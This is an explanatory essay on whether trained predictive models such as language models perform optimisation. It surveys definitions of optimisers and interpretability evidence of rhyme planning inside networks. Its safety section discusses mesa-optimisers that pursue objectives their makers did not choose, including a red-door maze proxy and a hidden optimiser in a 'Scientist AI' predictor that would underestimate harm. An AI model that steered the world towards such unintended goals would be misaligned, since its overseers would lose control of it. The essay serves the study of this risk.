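# When a learned predictive model counts as performing optimisation

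## Predictive models and what "performing optimisation" could mean

A predictive model is a system that assigns probabilities to data it has not yet received, such as the next word of a sentence or tomorrow's temperature. Engineers now build most such models by machine learning. A program compares the model's predictions with a large stock of past data and adjusts the numbers inside the model, sometimes billions of them, until the predictions fit the data well. Nobody disputes that this adjustment is an optimisation process, but people disagree about whether the finished model itself optimises anything. They disagree partly about what happens inside trained networks and partly about what "optimisation" means. According to *Defining optimization*, an introduction to a core problem in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), nobody has yet produced an accepted formal definition of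 an optimising system.

### Training and running a model

The usual example is a next-token language model. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network computes a score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

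The scores depend on the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds the network real text and computes a loss, a number that is higher when the network gave the actual next word a lower probability. The program then adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which means working out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss and moving that weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

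We can work through one training step by treating the four scores as if they were the weights. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true next word, here "all". The slope of the loss for each score is then the model's probability minus the right answer (1 for "all", 0 for the rest), which gives −.56, .33, .15 and .08. A step of size 1 against the slope raises the score of "all" to about 1.76 and lowers the other three, so the probability of "all" rises from .44 to about .64. Real training takes a great many steps, each much smaller and spread over all the weights.

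After training, the weights stay fixed. To write text, a program draws a word from the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. The network's input then includes its own earlier outputs, whereas during training it always received the true preceding text, whatever it had predicted. A prompt changes the context and the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its scores) but, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, not the weights. So if a language model optimises anything while it runs, it must do so in those activations or in the text it writes and rereads.

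Learned weather models have the same two phases. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, trained the current ensemble version of its AIFS model for 300,000 steps on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it for another 7,900 steps on more recent data. The finished network produces a forecast in minutes. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that such models forecast by predicting each new state of the atmosphere from their own earlier predictions, much as a language model continues its own text.

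Chat models go through two further stages after next-word training. Developers first tune them on instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning or another reward-based method to train them towards answers that people prefer. The last stage rewards outputs for how people judge them, not for predicting text. Here, "next-token language model" means a model that has had only next-word training.

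### Surprisal and the related quantities

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what was then observed. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the next word is "all", the toy model's surprisal is −log₂ .44, or 1.18 bits; if it is "that", the surprisal is 3.64 bits. Many authors shorten the word to "surprise", without implying any feeling.

Cross-entropy loss is average surprisal. Suppose that across all text the phrase continues with "all" half the time, "the" a quarter of the time, and "your" and "that" an eighth of the time each. Weighting the toy model's four surprisals by those frequencies gives a cross-entropy of 1.79 bits. The lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the text, 1.75 bits. A model that gave exactly the true frequencies would reach it, but no model could go lower, because the text itself is uncertain.

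The gap of 0.04 bits is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the true frequencies. It is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all the words, where p is a word's true frequency and q is the probability the model gives it. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Training cannot change how people have already written, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount. This holds only as long as the predictions do not affect what they predict.

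Bayes' rule gives the right way to revise a probability after an observation: multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then divide by the sum of these products. Say a storm is near on 30% of days, and the barometer falls on 80% of stormy days and 20% of the others. When the barometer falls, the probability of a storm is (.3 × .8) / (.3 × .8 + .7 × .2), or about .63.

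That calculation needs a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes, which a generative model provides. (Engineers also use "generative" more loosely, for any system that produces text or images.) For the barometer, the distribution has four entries: storm and fall .24, storm and no fall .06, no storm and fall .14, no storm and no fall .56. The total probability of a falling barometer is .24 + .14 = .38, so its surprisal is 1.40 bits. This sum is easy with two hidden causes but impossible to do exactly with millions, so people use approximations, some of which minimise a stand-in for surprisal called variational free energy.

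A world model also represents how states of the world lead to later states. In the weather example, a storm today is followed by a storm tomorrow with probability .6, and a calm day is followed by a storm with probability .2. Given today's falling barometer, the probability of a storm today is .63, so the probability of a storm tomorrow is .63 × .6 + .37 × .2, or about .45.

### Four claims

Someone who says that a predictive model "optimises" could mean any of four things.

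In the weakest sense, a model performs optimisation if optimisation produced it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. Their example is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in, but the cap does no searching. Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, gives his own liver as another example. Without it he would earn nothing, and it is hard to think of a change in its behaviour that would raise his bank balance much, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance. Evolution shaped the liver, and that already explains the connection between the two.

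"Performing optimisation" can also mean that a system's behaviour can be described as maximising or minimising some quantity. This condition is very easy to satisfy. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick meets it, with an objective that scores 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else. The softmax step in a language model is a more substantial example. For any list of scores, it outputs the probabilities that maximise the average score plus the entropy (in natural logarithms). So every language model, trained or untrained, maximises something each time it runs, although the computer only takes exponentials and divides at that step. Such descriptions are useful when the quantity is simple and predicts behaviour in new conditions, but they give no information about the mechanism.

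Saying that a system performs optimisation can be a claim about mechanism, meaning that it runs an optimisation process over its own beliefs or outputs, either comparing candidates or improving a single candidate step by step. *Two senses of “optimizer”* gives linear program solvers and gradient descent as examples. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model that does this a mesa-optimiser.

The strongest claim, and the one people usually worry about, is that the system steers the world towards some outcome. *Two senses of “optimizer”* distinguishes this from solving a problem, and counts humans as optimisers in the steering sense because they reliably push their surroundings in a certain direction. To count as steering, a system must keep bringing about the outcome when circumstances change. Having effects is not enough, since everything that produces output has some effect.

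None of the last three claims follows from the first, and neither running an optimisation nor steering implies the other. A program that finds the cheapest delivery route and prints it has finished optimising before anything outside the computer moves. The boundary between optimising and steering is a bit blurry in practice, since a solver is a physical machine and running it has side effects.

### Six test cases

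Six systems, some of them very simple, show how the claims come apart.

| System | Produced by optimisation | Fits an extremum description | Runs an optimisation | Steers the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling in a bowl | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Thermostat with heater | Yes, by its designers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weather-forecasting computer | Yes | Yes | Yes, over its beliefs | No |
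| Chess program that searches | Yes | Yes | Yes, over moves | Yes, on the board |
| Next-token language model | Yes | Yes, roughly | Disputed | Disputed |
| Forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

A ball in a bowl comes to rest where its potential energy is lowest, wherever it starts and even after a push. For this reason, *The ground of optimization* counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimising system. *Defining optimization* accepts the same result but grants that most people find such cases boring. Whether the ball and bowl "steer" anything or the ball is just falling depends on the definition.

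A simple thermostat switches the heater on when the room drops below 20 degrees and off when it is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the room returns to 20. The thermostat is steering the temperature in the plain sense, but it only compares one temperature with one setting and never evaluates alternatives, so people who think optimisation requires search will not call it an optimiser.

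The weather computer is the clearest case of optimisation with no steering. Before it can forecast, it has to estimate the present state of the atmosphere from a previous short-range forecast and many imperfect observations. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes this as minimising a cost function, which penalises an estimate for differing from the earlier forecast and from the observations, each weighted by its reliability. For example, suppose the earlier forecast of a single temperature is 10 degrees with an error variance of 2, and a thermometer reads 13 with an error variance of 1. The cost of an estimate x is (x − 10)²/4 + (x − 13)²/2, which is 4.5 at 10 degrees, 2.25 at 13, and a minimum of 1.5 at 12. The real system does this for the whole atmosphere in four rounds. In each round, it compares a detailed simulation with the observations and then computes a correction at lower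 resolution.

This is Bayes' rule in another form. Bannister's *Variational data assimilation* shows that the state that minimises the cost function is the most probable state given the observations. The computer improves its own estimate of the weather, but its output doesn't change the weather. ECMWF's learned model takes its starting state from this process and then runs a trained network forward, so that network alone is in much the same position as the language model.

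A searching chess program tries out moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best score. It also reaches winning positions against opponents trying to stop it, so it steers, but only within the game. *Two senses of “optimizer”* similarly treats a reinforcement-learning agent as an optimiser confined to the environment it runs in.

The language model is the first case that is really disputed. Training pushed it towards low cross-entropy, and on familiar kinds of text it achieves low values, though not the lowest possible. A single run through the network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, which might amount to comparing several ways the text could continue or might just apply patterns that training has already found. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* treats these as two ends of a spectrum, with humans somewhere in between.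 Researchers often can't tell where a given network sits from its inputs and outputs alone, so they have to look inside it. When the surrounding program always picks the most probable word, it is choosing a maximum from a list, but this matters little to the question. The model's words also affect its readers and its own later predictions, but that doesn't establish whether they steer towards any particular outcome.

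For the last case, imagine a trusted forecaster that publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. A low figure reassures depositors, while a high one leads them to withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. The forecaster plainly influences the world, so surprisal can now fall either because the forecast gets closer to what would have happened anyway or because publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely. People dispute whether the forecaster steers the world, and whether it has to run some kind of search to find a figure that will still be right once the public has read it.

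### Why the distinction matters for safety

A system that steers the world may pursue something its makers did not choose. Hubinger and colleagues warn that training could produce a network that runs a powerful optimisation procedure even if no programmer intended it. A pure predictor is often proposed as a safer alternative. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals, and that could also vet the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives such a predictor a supervisory role within a wider set of controls. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In their proposal, developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what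 happens after it gives an answer. Training optimises this predictor as it does any other model, but to be safe in the intended way, the predictor must not itself steer the world. Withholding the reward removes one reason for it to learn to steer, but training might still produce a network with an optimiser inside it, which *Safety from Honesty* treats as a remaining concern. The paper argues that a dangerous optimiser of this kind would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that predictors with this pattern of errors are very rare among those that training could produce.

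## Definitions of optimisation: internal search, steering and convergence

Whether a trained predictor contains an optimiser depends on the definition of "optimiser". Some definitions are based on the algorithm a system runs, and others on where the system ends up or how unlikely that result was. A chess program that searches meets all of these definitions, a thermostat meets only some, and for most of them it is unclear whether a language model qualifies.

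### Search inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar candidates for ones that score well on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. An objective function is a rule that gives each candidate a score. A program that lists chess moves at random is not an optimiser because it doesn't score them. Nor is a thermostat, which has a target temperature but never compares candidates. The definition depends only on the algorithm that the system physically runs, so two systems could behave identically even if one was an optimiser and the other looked up its answers in a table.

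In machine learning the definition applies at two levels. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser, since it searches through possible weights, and its loss or reward the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below"), and the score it uses is the mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network running a search algorithm and doesn't imply a separate agent inside it. TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning network whose designers built in a tree search over its own representation of future states, illustrates what such a search could look like. Training might in principle produce something similar without it being designed in.

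The two objectives can differ, because programmers choose only the first. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It is rewarded for reaching doors, but heading for anything red would have earned the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to the red objects. For a network trained only to predict text, the base objective is low cross-entropy. If such a network runs a search, the search may use a different score, as long as using that score led to good predictions on the training text.

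Requiring an objective to be "explicitly represented" can exclude programs that improve their answer at every step. One example is a program that repeats a single instruction: replace y with y × (1.5 − x × y² / 2). This is Newton's method for finding 1/√x. With x set to 4 and a first guess of 0.4, y goes to 0.472, then 0.498, then 0.49998, approaching 0.5. The program never calculates the quantity it is reducing, which is the gap between x and 1/y². The definition could be relaxed to allow any objective that an engineer could work out fairly directly from the mechanism, without running the whole program and calling its result the objective. The relaxed version suits neural networks better, since nobody expects to find a formula written out among the weights.

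The definition's reliance on "search" is harder to fix. Suppose two solvers minimise the function x² − 6x + 11, which is convex, meaning that it has a single valley. One starts from a guess and steps downhill. The other differentiates the function to get 2x − 6, sets that to zero and solves for x = 3, without considering any other value of x. Under a literal reading of the definition, only the first is an optimiser, although both solve the same problem and return the same answer. Hubinger and colleagues leave room for this kind of case. They worry about a system that pushes coherently towards an unsafe objective. They assume that search makes this likely, but grant that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

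### Convergence from many starting states

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without reference to internal structure. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The system includes everything involved, so for a house under construction it includes the builders and their food as well as the bricks. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it.

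A program that finds the square root of 2 shows how this works for a computation. It minimises (x² − 2)², which is zero at the right answer, by repeatedly moving x a small step against the slope, 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.05 and a first guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the guess moves to 1.2, then to 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 0.5 halfway through, the program moves it to 0.675, continues upwards and finishes with the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. The basin has edges. With these settings, first guesses between 0 and about 2.6 lead to 1.414, but a guess of exactly 0 never moves because the slope there is zero.

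Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier across the slope can stop a ball from reaching the bottom of a valley. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the robot and ball together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. The combined system is also easier to redirect, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top, whereas no tiny change to the valley would do that. It also has one part that does the optimising and another that it acts on. A growing tree has no such division, yet it keeps growing towards full size after someone cuts off a branch. Billiard balls do not meet the definition at all, because moving one mid-game changes where they all come to rest.

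In her review of *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that mathematicians already call this an attractor. She also thought the clause about disturbances was redundant, since a system that stays inside its basin will converge anyway. Her main objection was that the definition leaves out learning. In her view, an agent can steer any world in a class without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that condition, bacteria and runaway global warming also count as optimising systems, and the risks they pose need quite different solutions from the risks of AI.

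The algebraic solver is also a problem for Flint's definition. The memory cell for its answer can start with any number in it and ends up holding 3, so we could call "any number" the basin and "3" the target. But if someone changes the answer after the program has finished, nothing changes it back. Running the program in a loop fixes this, because each pass writes 3 again, but a looped program that just writes 7 passes the same test. A defender can accept that both are optimising systems, but the definition then misses the obvious difference that only the solver has found a minimum. Kosoy's condition helps to separate them, because the solver finds a different minimum when given a different function, while the other program still writes 7.

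### Counting bits of optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimisation by how small a target a process has hit. The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and the probability of each outcome without optimisation. Optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of 1 over the total probability of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred.

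Suppose ten coins lie on a table and we want as many heads as possible. There are 1,024 arrangements, all equally likely if someone has just tossed the coins. If all ten show heads, only 1 arrangement in 1,024 is at least as good, so the result counts as 10 bits of optimisation. If nine show heads, 11 arrangements are at least as good (the ten with a single tail, and all heads), so the result counts as about 6.5 bits.

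The score in bits depends heavily on the baseline. If the coins were weighted to land heads 90% of the time, all ten would show heads in about 35% of tosses, and that result would score only 1.5 bits. The score also depends on the preference, since any arrangement of ten fair coins scores 10 bits for somebody who wanted exactly that one. To deal with this, Yudkowsky requires that assuming an optimiser with a certain aim and a certain power should shorten the description of what happens, and that no better description avoids the assumption. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is a sufficient description. The assumption is useful when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can predict a narrow final outcome, even after interfering with the system. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict a system by treating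 it as a rational agent.

Whether to call something an optimiser depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person's behaviour from the physical workings of their brain, without referring to what the person wants.

A high score is also weaker evidence for an optimiser than it seems. If we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though it would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times. The score also doesn't measure effort. Finding the highest point on a single smooth hill can score the same number of bits as finding it in a landscape full of hills, though the second is much harder for most methods. One reply, in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, is that the measure implicitly accounts for time and memory, because a system that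 runs out of either before it achieves anything scores zero. But the measure still doesn't distinguish a quick success from a slow one.

### The bottle cap, the liver and the Go master

Some definitions say that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or randomly rearranged. By this test, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, because the bottle would soon lose its water without it. Filan used this example against such definitions, but conceded that it doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky's version, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than one involving aims. He was uncomfortable with this objection, because a badly flawed optimiser might be easy to predict from its source code, and he thought it should still count as an optimiser. The objection doesn't apply to his liver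 example, since a liver is complicated and has no simple description as a rigid object.

Filan later gave a counterexample in the other direction in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024). He imagines playing Go well by thinking through possible moves and picking good ones, while the champion Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning, so by the comparison test he is optimising for a loss, which is absurd. One response is that he is really aiming to win by himself, which his removal would prevent. But if we can change the goal whenever the test gives the wrong answer, we need to limit which goals are allowed, for example by preferring simple ones. Even then, the test has trouble with people who are mistaken about their situation, as Filan is when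 he doesn't know that Shin is behind him.

Flint rules out the bottle cap as an optimiser because the target states and the basin are the same set: the water starts in the bottle and stays there. Enlarging the basin to include water anywhere in the room would not make the cap qualify, because water outside the bottle doesn't go back in. A cap that let molecules in but never out would qualify, which seems fair, since the room's water vapour would gather in the bottle. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the optimiser, because optimisation is done by a whole system rather than by one of its parts. A person earning money forms an optimising system together with the economy, and the liver is a part that the system needs.

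Another way to separate a bottle cap from an optimiser is to test how well each withstands interference. An ordinary cap stays on until someone unscrews it, while a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing equipment would stay on even if people were determined to remove it. This test fits Flint's idea of robustness, but it gives a scale instead of a sharp line and requires running the system and attacking it. Filan wanted a definition that engineers could check by reading the code, because the point of identifying a dangerous optimiser is to avoid running it. In a later review of his own post, he said that as far as he knew nobody had found such a definition.

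### What makes a target set small

Flint's definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, and Yudkowsky's requires a probability for each set of outcomes. Neither gives a general rule for choosing the measure. If an engineer adds ten spare memory bits to a thermostat, and its chip sets them all to zero every second, there are 1,024 times as many starting states, because each bit can start as 0 or 1, but no more target states. By a naive count of states, the thermostat has gained 10 bits of optimisation, though it heats the room exactly as before.

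We could require the simplest adequate description of the system, which would leave out anything unnecessary. But people may disagree about which description is simplest, and about which sets of states are natural enough to count as targets. For example, a metal bar settles to an even temperature from almost any starting distribution of heat, but it is unclear whether it is optimising for evenness. Some goals have no target set. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible always prefers a higher speed, so a graded score describes the goal better than a line between success and failure.

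Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* starts from the fact that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact starting states can never merge into one. A ball released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, but friction has passed the information about where it started to the molecules of the bowl and the air as heat. Only part of the world can therefore converge, and the information about its starting state must go either into the surroundings as waste heat or into the optimiser's own memory. The exception is an optimiser that already has information about the thing it is changing, which it can use to reduce disorder there without adding disorder elsewhere.

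Daniel C then proposes measuring disorder by algorithmic entropy, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the state. Gas squeezed into one corner has a shorter description than gas spread at random. The length depends slightly on the programming language but not on an observer's beliefs, so it would give "small" a meaning independent of those beliefs. Someone still has to choose how finely to describe the states and which part of the world to look at. Clearing ten random bits of spare memory would also still count, because it does reduce entropy. Excluding that reduction because nobody cares about it takes a preference, as in Yudkowsky's measure.

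### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that "optimiser" covers two quite different kinds of process. A selection process, such as training a network, can evaluate any candidate and discard it, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile makes a single flight, and every turn affects both its chance of hitting the target and the turns it can make next.

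We can measure the optimisation power of selection fairly objectively by comparing the winning candidate with one picked at random from the same list. A controller has no such list, so to measure how well a missile steers, we have to decide what an unoptimised missile would have done. It could have flown straight, fallen to the ground or turned at random.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not control, and Demski thinks this exclusion isn't obviously right. Thermostats don't worry anyone, but a plant is like a very complex thermostat that achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile might even contain a simple model of the world and a representation of its target, and still compute its steering from a formula without any search. A trained network of this kind wouldn't plan a betrayal in advance,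 but it could still do serious harm. Chess programs combine selection and control. Playing is control because each move in a real game is final, but the program chooses its move by selection among imagined ones. The quality of that search is limited by the program's model of the game, but success at control depends on what happens on the actual board.

The boundary between selection and control is not sharp. Demski considers a search in which testing candidates takes so many resources that it can't test any. It has to produce one answer from what it knows about the objective, such as the objective's source code, which makes it pure control. The algebraic solver is very similar, since it takes in the formula and outputs a single answer. Demski also tries defining control as optimisation where every step counts and selection as optimisation where only the end result does, but notes that evolution,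 which is clearly selection, is closer to this definition of control. He suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, but says he is still somewhat confused.

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem, the subject of *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), connects control with information. Suppose a room is equally likely to be one degree too warm or one degree too cold, and a controller can only raise or lower the temperature by one degree. If it acts blindly, two temperatures are still equally likely afterwards, so it has removed no uncertainty. With a sensor that supplies one bit of information, it gets the temperature right every time and removes one bit of uncertainty. In general, a controller can remove more uncertainty than the best blind controller, but only by as much as the information it shares with its surroundings. *Goal directed optimisation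 requires information* (2026) extends the result from reducing uncertainty to pursuing a goal. The difference matters because holding the room at a steady 45 degrees also reduces uncertainty, whether or not 45 degrees is the goal. Sharing information with the surroundings is still much less than having a world model, since this controller needs only a one-bit sensor and a bowl can bring a ball to rest without any sensor.

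### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of optimiser by when the optimising happens. A direct optimiser searches afresh for each problem x, looking for the answer a that minimises some loss L(x, a). An amortised optimiser computes f(x), using a function f already fitted to many solved problems. "Amortised" is an accounting word for spreading a cost over time, and here a long training run means that each later answer takes little computation.

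The square-root program above is direct because it runs its descent again for each new number. An amortised version might use a straight line fitted to two solved cases, √1 = 1 and √4 = 2. The line is f(x) = (x + 2)/3, and it gives 1.33 for the square root of 2, close to the true value of 1.41. For the square root of 100 it gives 34, while a direct method with suitable step sizes would still find 10. Neural networks fit far better functions than this, but Millidge expects their performance on unfamiliar problems to depend in the same way on how well the fitted function generalises. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would still be limited to the best guess that its training data support.

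The difference between direct and amortised optimisation could matter for safety, because a direct optimiser given more computing time can find a solution unlike any it has produced before. Millidge expects an amortised optimiser to stay closer to its past behaviour. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, for example, searches through possible moves in Go, using trained networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions.

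Millidge classes nearly all of modern machine learning, including language models, as amortised. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, training did the optimising and the finished network may do none. A mesa-optimiser is then roughly a direct optimiser that training has produced inside an amortised one, perhaps because solving certain problems from scratch was the best way to predict the answers. Millidge thought direct optimisation would be hard to achieve within a single run of the network, which takes a fixed number of steps and cannot loop or branch. It might be easier across several runs, since a language model can write intermediate results into its text and read them back. The objection to the claim about single runs is that it is unclear what direct optimisation requires, and networks without loops can still compute a very wide range of things.

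### Verdicts on the six test cases

The table applies each definition to the six test cases. Some entries are judgement calls, especially for systems absent from the original discussions.

| System | Internal search | Robust convergence | Bits of optimisation | Selection or control | Direct or amortised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling in a bowl | No | Yes, weakly | Physics describes it better | Neither | Neither |
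| Thermostat with heater | No | Yes | Several, but a simple rule describes it as well | Control | Neither: a fixed rule |
| Weather-forecasting computer | Yes, over estimates of the current weather | Yes, in its memory; not in the weather | Many, over estimates | Selection | Direct for the estimate; amortised if a trained network then makes the forecast |
| Chess program that searches | Yes | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Many | Control, using selection | Direct, often with amortised parts |
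| Next-token language model | Unknown without looking inside | Mostly no | Depends on the preference assumed | Unclear | Amortised, perhaps with direct parts |
| Forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome | Depends on how it picks its figure | Depends on how the public reacts | Depends on the preference assumed | Control, if it steers at all | Could be either |

The thermostat fails any test that requires search, but it passes Flint's because the room returns to 20 degrees after a disturbance. It is also easier to redirect than a ball in a bowl, since turning the dial sends the room to a new temperature. If the room could otherwise have been at any of 32 equally likely temperatures, and only 20 degrees is acceptable, keeping it there counts as 5 bits of optimisation. But the rule "the heater comes on below 20 degrees" is enough to predict everything the thermostat does, so by Yudkowsky's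 second condition we gain nothing by calling it an optimiser. Which definition to use depends on its purpose. Someone looking for hidden planning in trained networks can safely leave thermostats out, while someone worried about any system that resists interference has a reason to include them.

For the language model, people disagree about the definition and also lack some of the facts. The model fails Flint's test in most cases, because changing the prompt usually changes where the text ends up, whereas a chess program keeps heading for a win from any position. A model that drifted into repeating one phrase from any starting text would pass, but only in the way that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl does. The score in bits can be high or meaningless. With the toy vocabulary of four words, random choice would pick the most likely word ten times in a row with a probability of 1 in 4¹⁰,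 so a model that does this scores 20 bits. That score assumes a preference for likely text, but "it writes likely text" already describes the behaviour without mentioning a preference. In Demski's terms, picking the top word from a list of scores is the simplest kind of selection. Each word also changes what can sensibly follow, which looks like control, although it isn't clear what the model would be controlling.

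Internal search is the one test in the table that more facts about the language model's activations could settle.

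## Evidence of search and planning inside trained predictors

Researchers have looked for internal search in language models, chess networks and small models built for research. Their findings usually have three possible explanations. The network may be running an internal search, scoring several candidates and picking among them. It may only be looking ahead, working out a likely later step and using it to choose the present one without comparing alternatives. Or it may have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the same answer as a search without representing any later step, as when a chess player plays a familiar attack on sight.

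Many experiments start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact, such as a future word, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. Ablation sets an activation to zero, and steering adds a chosen list of numbers to it.

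If a network looks ahead, changing its representation of a later step should change its present choice. If it searches, it should also contain a score for each candidate, and lowering the best candidate's score should make it switch to the next best. If it relies on a shortcut, it has no representation of a later step to change, and it should do badly where the learned rule no longer holds.

### Planned words in language models

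Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the first line fixes the rhyme sound well before the model has to write the rhyming word. If the first line ends in "fright", for example, the second might end in "night". In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. On average, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the start of the second line. This is consistent with the model choosing a rhyme before it began writing that line.

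In a patching experiment, Ma and Rui ran each model on a second prompt, with "fear" in place of "fright", for example, and copied the activations from its line break into the original run. In Gemma-3-27B, copying one layer's activations made 63% of the second lines rhyme with the second prompt's word (95% interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each). Copying every layer at once gave a rate of 67% in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in the other 13 models. Patching the last word of the first line worked well in nearly all of them. So the largest Qwen and Llama models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it from there, and used the last word of the first line instead.

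In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information from one position to another. Patching only the route through those five heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while patching random heads had no effect. They leave open whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break or the rhyme information there matters only when someone inserts it.

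Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned rhymes. As Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?*, the Anthropic team gave the model a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When the team suppressed the activation components for "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended with "habit" much more often, and the earlier part of the line changed to fit the new ending. They could also make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting that word. The evidence came from a few examples in one closed model, and Anthropic cautioned that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

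Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test on a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the resulting lines were odd.

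A plan should also shape the words that lead up to the rhyme, and the 2026 studies disagree about how often this happens. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took couplets whose second line a model had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the same model complete the second line. If the model had planned the rhyme while writing the line, the remaining words should lead to that rhyme even without the first line. This happened more often than chance in every model. When the researchers had steered a model towards a different rhyme, its lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably.

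Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found much less planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They split the activations into features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a sound or a job. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in the larger models about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But when they kept the steering on, a model reached the new rhyme about as often from its original second line as from the line it had written under steering, so the new wording didn't seem to help. In most couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model began the second line with little planning and used something closer to a shortcut. Near the end of the line, features that mark the end of a line of verse became active and the model fetched the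 rhyme from the first line.

The two results may be compatible because the tests differ. Maar and colleagues measured how the wording affects the rhyme when nothing else indicates which rhyme to use. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the rhyme during their test, and a strong steering effect could hide a modest contribution from the wording.

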